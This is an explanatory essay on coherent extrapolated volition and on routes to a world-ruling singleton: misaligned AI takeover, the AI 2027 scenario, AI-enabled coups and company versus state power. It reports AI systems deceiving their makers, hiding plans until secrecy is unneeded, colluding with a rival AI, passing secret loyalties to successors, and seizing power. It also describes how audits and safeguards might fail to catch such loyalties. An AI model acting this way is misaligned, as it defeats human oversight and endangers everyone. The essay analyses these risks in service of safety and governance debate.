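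Moral change is not always moral growth, though. Any society is likely to approve of the changes that produced its present values, and would have approved of different ones if its history had been different. CEV addresses this by counting a change as an improvement only if it comes from learning facts, weighing arguments or becoming more like the person one wants to be, which rules out changes that came from propaganda.

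Another reason to use CEV is that it keeps the programmers from taking control of humanity's future. Yudkowsky calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else.

CEV should also give people less reason to fight over the design. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that both sides could accept, and extrapolating everyone's wishes is a candidate. If they are sure that Islam is true, they should expect well-informed people to come to believe it, so they lose nothing by agreeing.

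Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, makes the same point with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might agree to program in the scientific method.

I find the argument about conflict weaker than the other two.

The only groups with a reason to adopt CEV are those willing to share the future with everyone, and they have little reason to fight. In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader adds that weighting everyone equally would take much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to refuse. If the aim were only to avoid conflict, the builders would have to offer each powerful party enough to keep it from defecting.

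### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

Bostrom considers two alternatives to CEV. Under one of these, "moral rightness", the AI would use its superior intelligence to work out what is objectively right, and then do it. Human wishes would count only as far as morality required.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström discusses the main danger. Suppose the AI discovers that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die.

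"Moral permissibility" is a weaker requirement. The AI would choose, from the morally permissible actions, the one that humanity's CEV preferred. Most people think morality leaves them some choice and doesn't, for example, oblige them to give away everything they own. If they are right, humanity could have a future of its own choosing. But if the only permissible action is the one that produces the most pleasure, this instruction also leads to hedonium.

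Bostrom would rather set aside a preserve, such as the Milky Way, for people and animals. That would still leave a hundred billion other galaxies for the AI to use to produce pleasure. He accepts that this means not always putting morality first, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

Häggström disagrees because the other galaxies are the same under both plans, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. There, Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones, which by the AI's morality would be by far the worst act anyone had ever committed. Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference, but denies that it is compatible with taking morality so seriously. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015), the reader diegocaleiro defended the preserve partly by arguing that people would still be uncertain about morality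 after the AI had finished thinking. This is the better defence, since keeping one galaxy is a sensible precaution if the theory might be wrong.

Häggström also doubts that an objective morality exists, and suggests telling the AI to shut down or do something harmless if it finds none. Yudkowsky thinks CEV already covers the possibility that one exists, because if some moral argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, their extrapolated selves would accept it and the AI would act on it.

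### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of all living people, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. On Arbital, he considers several wider groups. Other mammals might have wishes that people would find horrifying, and including them would build in a moral judgement about animals that nobody could later undo. If people would decide on reflection that animals or the dead should have a say, people's extrapolated wishes can give them one.

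He also has a political reason for excluding animals and dead people, which is that they cannot withdraw their support from the project. Small children can't either, but he includes them because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might object to leaving them out, and ignoring powerless living people seems unkind. At least the first and last of these reasons also apply to chimpanzees. His best reply is that a minority who cared strongly about animals could probably protect them, since few people would gain much by hurting them.

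The critical reader on Arbital lists other ways to assign weight: by present influence, equally among everyone who has ever lived, or partly to future generations. Each has its supporters. Copying minds would make the problem worse, because a person who made a million copies of himself before the AI started might claim a million shares.

### Whether the wishes agree

Yudkowsky expects more agreement than one might think, because he thinks many disputes rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people wish they did not have. He also thinks hatred tends to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions. Love adds up, because someone like Gandhi, who loves everyone, opposes nobody.

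People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. If they agree only on some matters, the AI should act on those and leave the rest alone. For instance, almost everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they needn't agree on pizza toppings. If the AI finds no agreement even about the paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect a fault in the method. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and shut down safely.

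An early criticism, *SIAI CV critique*, asks how shutting down would stop other people from building a superintelligence by other means. In a close race, it would give the lead to a rival that may not have consulted anybody. The builders would be under great pressure to keep adjusting the method until it produced an answer.

People could also agree on something unpleasant. Yudkowsky considers a world in which most people turn out to be selfish even after reflection. They might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He thinks this unlikely, but he did not want the programmers to rule it out in advance, because that would impose their own morality on everybody.

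### Whether the method decides the answer

Even if one method produced a clear answer, another might produce a different one. In the vaccine example, the AI could let Lin discuss her father's death with her neighbours before or after she reflects on her anger. One order might lead her to forgive them and the other to hate them. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting points may lead to different stable results, but he doesn't mind, provided each result is a good place to live.

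His critics have a stronger example. Bostrom once suggested a "parliament" for combining ethical theories, in which delegates bargain and can concentrate their influence on the issues they care about most. In one version, if the bargaining fails, a lottery makes one delegate dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this version gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants others to suffer.

Suppose 99 percent of people would create a heaven worth +1 to everyone, and 1 percent would create a hell worth −100. The value of the lottery to the 99 percent is

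0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so the 99 percent would do better to give the whole future to the 1 percent in return for a promise not to build hell.

Yudkowsky agreed in a note he added in 2023, writing that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw is in one bargaining rule, and a different rule would avoid it. But the rule had looked fair, and an AI that followed it correctly could have caused a disaster.

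A very detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to use cruder models for its predictions. He worried that these could bias the results, particularly about which simulations are conscious.

### Consent that nobody gave

Under CEV, the AI would act on its prediction that people would agree, without anyone having actually agreed. Yudkowsky thinks people should not treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's true wishes better than Fred does. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are too bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives.

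He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which might predict much better and have no appetite for power. That addresses the risk of error and abuse, but not whether the AI has the authority to act. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably agree, but has to ask a patient who is awake, however reliable the prediction. Humanity can be asked too, so an AI should get its consent rather than rely on a prediction.

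Yudkowsky concedes much of this. "A CEV has no moral authority," he writes, and people who disagree with it have no duty to change their minds. He defends it as emergency first aid for a species in danger of extinction. This is a reasonable defence of stopping another AI from killing everyone, which nearly all actual people would also support, but a much weaker one of anything that large numbers of them oppose.

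### How much the builders decide

The builders would choose whose volition to extrapolate, how to do it and when to start. Yudkowsky acknowledges that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He would let the builders stop the project but not adjust its result to their liking. He would allow them about three attempts, which amounts to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

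Somebody might also have to check the result before the AI acted on it, because an undetected error could kill everyone. Yudkowsky suggests a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted future and answers only yes or no. But a good future might shock the judge. An American from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the year 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

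The judge might also miss a real problem. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI has to leave out almost everything when it describes a whole future to a person. It can point out a worrying detail only if it already suspects that the person would mind. If the AI is wrong about people's values and doesn't know how, a preview may not help much.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes a more elaborate check in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI would work out everyone's CEV and then the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. The contributors' CEV could accept or reject everyone's CEV but not edit it. After a rejection, the AI would work out everyone's CEV again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection, the AI would shut down.

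This gives the contributors less power than choosing the AI's goals directly would, but it gives them a veto that nobody else has. A large investor would also have more of this power than a junior engineer. The builders could not avoid having some power of this kind, because they would decide whether to have a veto.

### Too hard for a first attempt

Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV for anyone's first superintelligence. On Arbital, he says it is meant for projects that are extremely confident they can align an AI to complicated goals. A sovereign with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than an AI with a limited task. Even phrases such as "know more" are full of value judgements, so the builders might first need an AI that reliably understands what people mean.

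He would start with a "Task AGI", an AI that carries out limited tasks and could do one relatively simple thing to end the immediate danger. CEV might then be a goal that everyone in the project could accept for their second AI. He thought this order was wiser if AGI was 20 years away or less.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains why he expects a first attempt to be fragile. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function called the sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one worked better. He thinks alignment probably has simple, robust solutions too, but that nobody will have found them by the first critical try. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, is more optimistic. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he rejects Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build into an AI. Even if Davis is right about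 ordinary good behaviour, CEV requires much more, because the AI has to predict the considered wishes of billions of people.

Despite his change of emphasis, Yudkowsky still presents coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) on Arbital as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, if its makers could be sure of aligning it. The Wikipedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition* states that he called the concept outdated almost immediately after publishing it. But when he wrote in the 2004 paper that the essay was "already obsolete", he was referring to its confusion of CEV as a starting process with CEV as a permanent place to live.

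Some newer work relies more on existing institutions. The Wikipedia article cites a 2025 paper by Saša Josifović in the journal *AI and Ethics*, which treats legal and administrative frameworks as foundations for aligning AI with human volition. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists CEV among earlier attempts that have limitations, then discusses a constitution for superintelligence. People can read a constitution and argue about it before it takes effect, which they can't do with a prediction of their own wishes. But a constitution might make its drafters' mistakes permanent unless later generations could amend it.

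### An AI that nobody chose

An AI could also come to rule in a way its makers didn't intend. They might have meant to build a genie or a tool, or a sovereign with different goals. In Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that learns to make people smile fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces, and one that learns to please its users builds ever larger records of its own reward.

Such an AI could follow Bostrom's takeover scenario, in which it hides its plans until it no longer needs secrecy. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the reading group, the AI might then begin by killing people so that they can't resist.

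The AI would end up ruling with goals that resulted from its makers' mistakes. It would have no reason to consult anyone or to give up power later. Its decisions would affect far more than the people alive at the time. Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy within reach could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives, and the AI would decide what to do with all of it.

Davis objects to Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Bostrom makes this comparison because a fairly small increase in brain size gave our ancestors enormous power over other animals. Davis points out that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, so a superintelligence might instead compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse.

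One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argued that people owe their power mainly to culture, meaning their ability to store knowledge and pass it on. This partly supports Davis, since raw intelligence would not be enough. But AI can easily store knowledge and share it between copies, so the argument offers little reassurance. Davis's objection is a reason to be less certain of a takeover, but it doesn't establish which kind of advantage would be decisive.

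### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast, written as a detailed story, of how superintelligence might arrive. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. At the time, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

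The story splits when there are signs that OpenBrain's best AI is misaligned. A small committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company, and people come to trust the successor and give it more authority. The successor then makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, and the two design a joint successor that both governments accept by treaty as the guardian of peace between them. The treaty, which people thought would protect them, helps bring this AI to power, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

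In the "slowdown" ending, the committee investigates, finds that the AI has been deceiving its makers and shuts it down. OpenBrain builds more transparent AIs and uses them to build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI is still misaligned, and it secretly betrays the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources in space. That government falls, and the world's countries join a federation under the name of the United Nations, with the United States plainly in control.

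Humanity survives in the slowdown ending, but the superintelligence follows instructions rather than CEV, so the people who can instruct it hold the power, regardless of the federation's constitution. For most of the story, these are the committee members, whom nobody elected to govern the world.

The race ending was written first, and the other was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same beginning. Both lead to a singleton, which reflects the belief that a lead in AI would be decisive, so the story is not independent evidence for that belief. It does illustrate how much could depend on one decision by a few people. In both endings, they have to judge whether an AI is deceiving them while a rival is only months behind.

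## Rule through obedient AI: a company or a head of government

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the superintelligence does what its makers want, and an unelected committee becomes extraordinarily powerful. Alignment makes an AI reliable for whoever gives the orders, but it doesn't determine who that is or what they may order. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI that reliably obeyed its operators could produce states that are less accountable to their citizens, more stable and more totalitarian than any before them.

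### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The army refused to fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The unit's officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

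One refusal rarely stops a ruler, who can replace a general but not most of an army. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, their soldiers killed hundreds of people or more, and a military court sent Xu to prison.

Civilian officials can obstruct a ruler more quietly. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Maria Nagawa describes bureaucrats who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate as an old protection for democracy, and warns that autocrats could use AI surveillance to find and remove them.

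The need for accomplices also makes a plot hard to hide. Suppose that 1,000 people have to know about a coup in advance, and that each has a 1 percent chance of warning the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is about 1 in 23,000. With only ten people, it is about 90 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but any similar figure gives a large difference between the two cases.

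AI could do the work of most of these people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines the "powerful AI" he worries about as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. By his definition, its owner could also run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much mental work as ten million people, more than four times the civilian workforce of the US federal government. Replacing soldiers and police would also require drones and robots.

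Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will make human workers unnecessary without anyone planning it. A would-be ruler could set out to make them unnecessary, starting with the people most likely to refuse orders.

### Dependence on engineers

Dictators have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones. A general who can win wars can also lead a coup, so many dictators appoint mediocre people and put up with bad government. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that AI seems to let dictators avoid this choice, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them with machines.

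China has tried to monitor its officials more closely with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Replacing officials with AI is still mostly at the announcement stage. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

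Gunitsky doubts that such plans will free a ruler from depending on other people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later sold the throne. They could delay a warning by a few hours, or change which threats the system reports, without the ruler noticing. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia gave technology workers exemptions from conscription and help with their mortgages, which suggests the government knew how much it needed them.

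Rulers can also depend on foreign companies for AI. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' AI plans. Most autocrats would have to rent the most advanced AI in this way, so they could hardly use it to rule the world if its suppliers objected.

Jie (Jason) Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance can identify a dissident, but a police officer still has to make the arrest, and officers can shirk, defect or disobey.

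These are good objections to what AI can do for a dictator now, but they are much weaker against superintelligence, which could maintain itself and control armed drones. Gunitsky expects AI to need its engineers for the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI would soon be fully autonomous. Even if that researcher is right, the engineers would matter a great deal until then, because they could decide whom the autonomous system obeyed.

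### Three ways to seize power

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of the human cooperation that coups have needed. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make such a coup possible. They think a single person might be able to carry one out, even in an established democracy.

**Singular loyalty.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person rather than the law or the office. Human soldiers in many countries swear loyalty to a constitution and may refuse an illegal order, but these systems would carry it out. A president could then ignore a court ruling or an election result and keep control of the army. The president could make this change openly, by presenting an automated force's unhesitating obedience to its commander-in-chief as ordinary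 military discipline.

**Secret loyalties.** The people who build an AI could make it loyal to themselves while it appeared to serve its users. This would suit the head of an AI company, who has no army but might supply software to one. If AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, an AI with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to them, and few people would be checking.

**Exclusive access.** A small group inside a company or government could keep the best AI for itself. The group would then have the equivalent of thousands or millions of outstanding strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while its opponents had ordinary staff and older AI. It could use this advantage to gain money and influence by means that looked legal, and resort to force only at the end.

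A single plot could combine all three. In one version, the head of a leading AI company lets only a few trusted colleagues use its newest system. They use it to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which passes the usual safety tests. The armed forces buy that model because they fear falling behind rival countries that are automating their own forces. It performs well for several years, and the military comes to depend on it. The head of the company then gives it an order that the generals can't override.

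Each step is hard. The colleagues might talk, an audit might find the loyalty, and governments or their armed forces might not give AI enough control over weapons for the last step to work. But hardly anyone outside the company has to cooperate knowingly.

A coup in one country would not by itself create a singleton. But Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to first seize the United States, or whichever country led in superhuman AI. The new ruler would gain its data centres, armed forces and intelligence agencies. Nuclear deterrence and sabotage by other states could still prevent the ruler from taking over other countries.

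The same post says that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. This is hard to accept as a general claim, because a misaligned AI might kill everyone, while most tyrants have wanted living subjects. The claim is more plausible if the ruler is cruel and has machines that could keep the regime going forever.

### Safeguards against a coup

Many of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose would restore some of the obstacles that human accomplices used to provide. AI companies should write rules about what their systems may help with, and enforce them against their own senior staff, including the chief executive, who would be the most dangerous user. An AI that refused to help plan a coup would do some of what the KGB officers did in 1991.

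Companies should also protect the training process from tampering and let auditors search their models for secret loyalties. Such audits would also help against AI that acts for itself, because a hidden loyalty to a person and an AI's own hidden goal may look similar from outside. Nobody can yet be sure of finding either. An audit would have to cover the AI systems that helped build the model as well, because one of them could reintroduce the loyalty after the audit.

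Companies should share their most advanced capabilities with several parties so that none has exclusive access. For example, a legislature and the courts could have AI as good as the executive's, which would help them notice and resist an unlawful plan. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

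Buying AI systems from several suppliers can make a coup more likely. If each of three suppliers independently has a 10 percent chance of having built in a secret loyalty, the chance that all three have done so is only 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one has is about 27 percent. Using several suppliers therefore reduces the risk if the honest systems can overpower a disloyal one, but increases it if one disloyal system is enough for a coup.

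The timing of safeguards matters as much as their design. Most politicians and executives now have reason to favour rules that bind everyone, because nobody knows who would be best placed to seize power. Once someone has a clear lead, that person will have much less reason to accept such rules. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that a concentration of power would probably reinforce itself, because those who held power could use their AI to keep it. According to the article, only a few dozen people at a handful of organisations are working to reduce the danger.

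### Whether a company could overpower a state

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks the leading AI company could become stronger than its own government. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she starts from the idea that defending against AI can require AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws before somebody else's AI finds them. Auditors may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud, and governments may need drones to stop drones.

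This is manageable as long as several companies sell AI of similar quality. Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. In a fast takeoff, she argues, that gap could make one company's AI so vastly better than the others that none of them would be an adequate defence against it. If that company were Anthropic, she writes, people might have to rely entirely on its model, Claude, for protection against Claude.

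With such a lead, the company could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces but train it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Cotra compares this to having double agents run the whole government. The company could instead keep its best system to itself and have it develop advanced weapons, perhaps good enough to threaten the US military.

A company that keeps its AI instead of selling it to the government depends on the government not knowing what it is doing. It would also have to manufacture weapons, and a private firm that started making armed drones in large numbers would attract attention. Selling the AI to the government therefore looks easier, though it requires the government's trust.

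One way to prevent either would be to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange and could make a takeover by AI more likely, since companies in a close race have less time for safety work. She is more interested in two other remedies.

Cotra would first require companies to sell every model they use internally. A company could no longer have a secret system years ahead of the ones its customers use, and its government could buy any model the company's engineers had. But some models may be too dangerous to sell. According to security expert Bruce Schneier's *Essays* (2026), Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding security vulnerabilities. It gave a select group of companies access so they could repair their software. Under a strict version of Cotra's rule, Anthropic would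 have had to sell the model to anyone or stop using it itself. A sensible compromise would be to guarantee access for governments and approved rivals.

Customers with access to the same model would still have less power than the company, which would own the data centres, could run more copies and might be able to switch off the customers' copies.

Cotra's other remedy is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone to secretly train in a different loyalty. This would be more useful against a chief executive than against a head of government, who may be able to change the law. In 1933, Hitler got the German parliament to pass an act that let his government make laws without parliament. An AI that only obeyed the law might have accepted this, so its instructions would also have to protect elections and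 courts.

Both remedies need a third party to check compliance. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a much weaker arrangement, which AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The "morally binding" commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. A board would be a poor safeguard against a coup plotted by a company leader who dominated it.

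### Whether the government would act first

Linch, a reader of Cotra's post, replied that partial or full nationalization of AI companies is much more likely. The executive branch might decide in detail what the most advanced AI is trained to do and when a company may release it. Leopold Aschenbrenner had similarly predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start its own superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it would be much more radical than such a project to give private executives military power and hope they would be benevolent dictators.

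Events in June 2026 give this reply some support. On 9 June Anthropic released a model called Fable. Schneier reports that three days later the American government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. The order covered the company's two most advanced models, according to Gunitsky, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

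A government that can do this in three days still has power over its AI companies. But Anthropic had put Fable on the market, where officials could see it, and the company complied. Cotra worries about a system that a company keeps to itself, or one that the government already relies on for defence. A government would find it far harder to shut down the AI that ran its air defences than a commercial product.

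Some people also support public ownership for reasons unrelated to coups. In August 2026, Schneier and Nathan Sanders called on the United States to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets rejected them, so that their models could serve democratic values rather than profit. Whether nationalization would achieve this depends on who controls the agency in charge. Linch expected it to bring its own problems of concentrated power. It would transfer control of AI from a chief executive to a head of government, who already commands an army.

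An AI company might gain power without having to fight its government. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which one AI company's executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises voters the most generous handouts wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads and believes. The government never reaches the point of having to send in soldiers, so the confiscation that Paul Christiano expected might never happen.

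But it would need the public to stay content for a very long time and the oligarchs to keep agreeing with each other. It would also have to work on other countries, whose voters and rulers might not share in the wealth.

### What the founders of AI companies feared

The people who run AI companies have worried about this danger for years. In the summer and autumn of 2017, OpenAI's founders negotiated over whether to turn their non-profit laboratory into a business. Elon Musk wanted control of the new company, at least at the start. Their emails later became part of the court record when Musk sued OpenAI.

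On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He said the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever replied that the negotiations had shown how important it was to him. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

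They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left its board in February 2018.

The emails show that the founders took the possibility of a dictatorship through AGI seriously in private, which makes their concern harder to dismiss as publicity. But they are poor evidence that such a dictatorship would work, because OpenAI had nothing close to AGI in 2017 and everyone involved was bargaining over control of a company. They also show that fear of dictatorship does little to settle who should be in control, since each founder could point to somebody else as the danger.

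In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees succeeded because the company could not run without them. A company whose AI did the research could ignore such a threat, even if its staff were trying to stop a dangerous leader.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also counts AI companies among the dangers, and admits that this is awkward for someone who runs one. He ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other autocracies with large data centres. Companies control data centres and the best models, know most about how to use them, and are in daily contact with millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much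 of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious.

Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance is good enough for companies with this much power, since its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let any one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. These promises are useful because breaking one would be a warning sign, though somebody outside the company would still have to notice.

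### A state that wins the race

A government that led in AI would not have to overcome its own country's army. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want that government to be democratic and its lead to last.

Aschenbrenner values a comfortable lead partly for safety reasons. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend some months on alignment at the critical moment, whereas with a two-month lead it might have to choose between caution and staying ahead. This is a sensible argument for preferring a large lead to a small one, but China can reason the same way, and if both countries speed up, neither gets the extra time it wanted.

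Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, keep them from its rivals and develop powerful AI quickly. The coalition would use its AI to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would be better off accepting the offer than fighting. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position that democracies enjoyed when the Soviet Union fell.

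A coalition that nobody could challenge and that could make binding decisions for its members would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. If its members kept their own forces and could leave, it would only be a very strong alliance. Amodei doesn't propose rule by one person, but his plan would give a few governments military AI that needs very few people to operate, and they could turn it on their own citizens. In the 2026 essay, he responds to this risk by calling for firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, even while democracies use AI for defence.

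Maurizio Tinnirello, who studies the international politics of AI, is less hopeful that good intentions would determine the outcome. In a 2018 book chapter, he applied offensive realism, a theory associated with the political scientist John Mearsheimer. It holds that states seek as much power as they can because they can never be sure of each other's intentions and have no higher authority to protect them. On this view, a state is safest as the hegemon, with no rival strong enough to threaten it. Mearsheimer thought that no state could become a global hegemon without clear nuclear superiority, partly because armies struggle to attack across oceans. Tinnirello argued that AI strengthens the incentive to seek global hegemony, which makes cooperation on safety harder.

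On this view, a democracy might try to dominate the world out of fear, without any wish to conquer. The theory explains arms races well. It is weaker at explaining why states sometimes stop, as South Africa did when it gave up its nuclear weapons, and it doesn't estimate how likely an attempt at domination is to succeed.

The United States currently has a large advantage in computing power. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that about three quarters of the capacity in the large AI clusters it had counted was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, so the true ratio between the two countries could be different. If the ratio is about five to one and both countries have equally efficient AI, the United States could run about five times as many AI workers as China.

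The gap makes it harder for China to overtake the United States, but doesn't rule it out. China could steal models, find more efficient methods or build up its own chip industry, and a long takeoff would give it time to do so. It would also benefit if American companies split their computing power among rival projects and commercial customers while the Chinese government put its own into a single project.

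If China won the race to superintelligent AI under its present system, power would already be concentrated in a very small leadership. In the United States, a president or a company would still have to get past Congress, the courts, the states and the voters before a handful of people could control the AI. Those institutions are an obstacle only while the officials and soldiers who enforce their decisions can refuse unlawful orders, or while the AI that replaces those people refuses such orders.

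### An estimate of the risk

According to *New 80k problem profile*, some researchers worry more about the head of an AI laboratory and others about a head of state. On 26 November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus, which tries to estimate both risks. It gives a probability of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

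Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of this risk. The two routes Nonplus gives the most weight are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that rely on a company leader add up to about 8 percent. Nonplus rates them lower mainly because a company's own government could notice the company's growing power and intervene.

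The 8 percent presumably leaves out an alliance between a company and a head of government, because in that case the government is helping. If so, companies would play a part in considerably more than 8 percent of the risk. An alliance also looks easier than either partner acting alone, because the company has the AI and the head of government has the army and the legal authority. The partners could turn against each other afterwards, but one of them would still rule.

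Cotra and nonplus may disagree about the explanation for the low figure. Nonplus expects a government to see the danger in time, but Cotra describes circumstances in which it might not, or might already depend on the company's AI for its defence. Her case is stronger if takeoff is faster, because officials would have weeks rather than years to understand what a company had built.

The 23 percent figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. The overall probability is 23 percent multiplied by the chance that both happen. If that chance were 30 percent, a number chosen only for illustration, these routes would add about 7 percentage points to the total risk.

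The estimate is also a judgement, because Nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Dividing a question into parts can expose a mistake, such as treating a hard step as automatic, but it can't make up for missing evidence, and nobody has ever observed an AI-enabled takeover of a country, let alone the world. The ranges around the figures are wide. The argument for ranking heads of government ahead of company leaders is clearer than the argument for the exact numbers.

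The estimate leaves out several kinds of singleton. It excludes a misaligned AI that rules for itself, because it assumes people have solved alignment. It also excludes a ruling party whose 200 leading members share power, and a democracy that dominates the world but remains answerable to its own voters. The estimate could also include a world that is not a singleton. If three dictators divided the Earth and none could defeat the others, fewer than 25 people would control the future, but there would be no single decision-maker.

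## World government by agreement, and how likely each route is

A company, a head of government or an AI might become a singleton against the wishes of nearly everyone else. States could also create one by agreeing to hand their most important powers to a common authority. Philosophers were arguing about this in the eighteenth century, and at least one political scientist thinks it is bound to happen.

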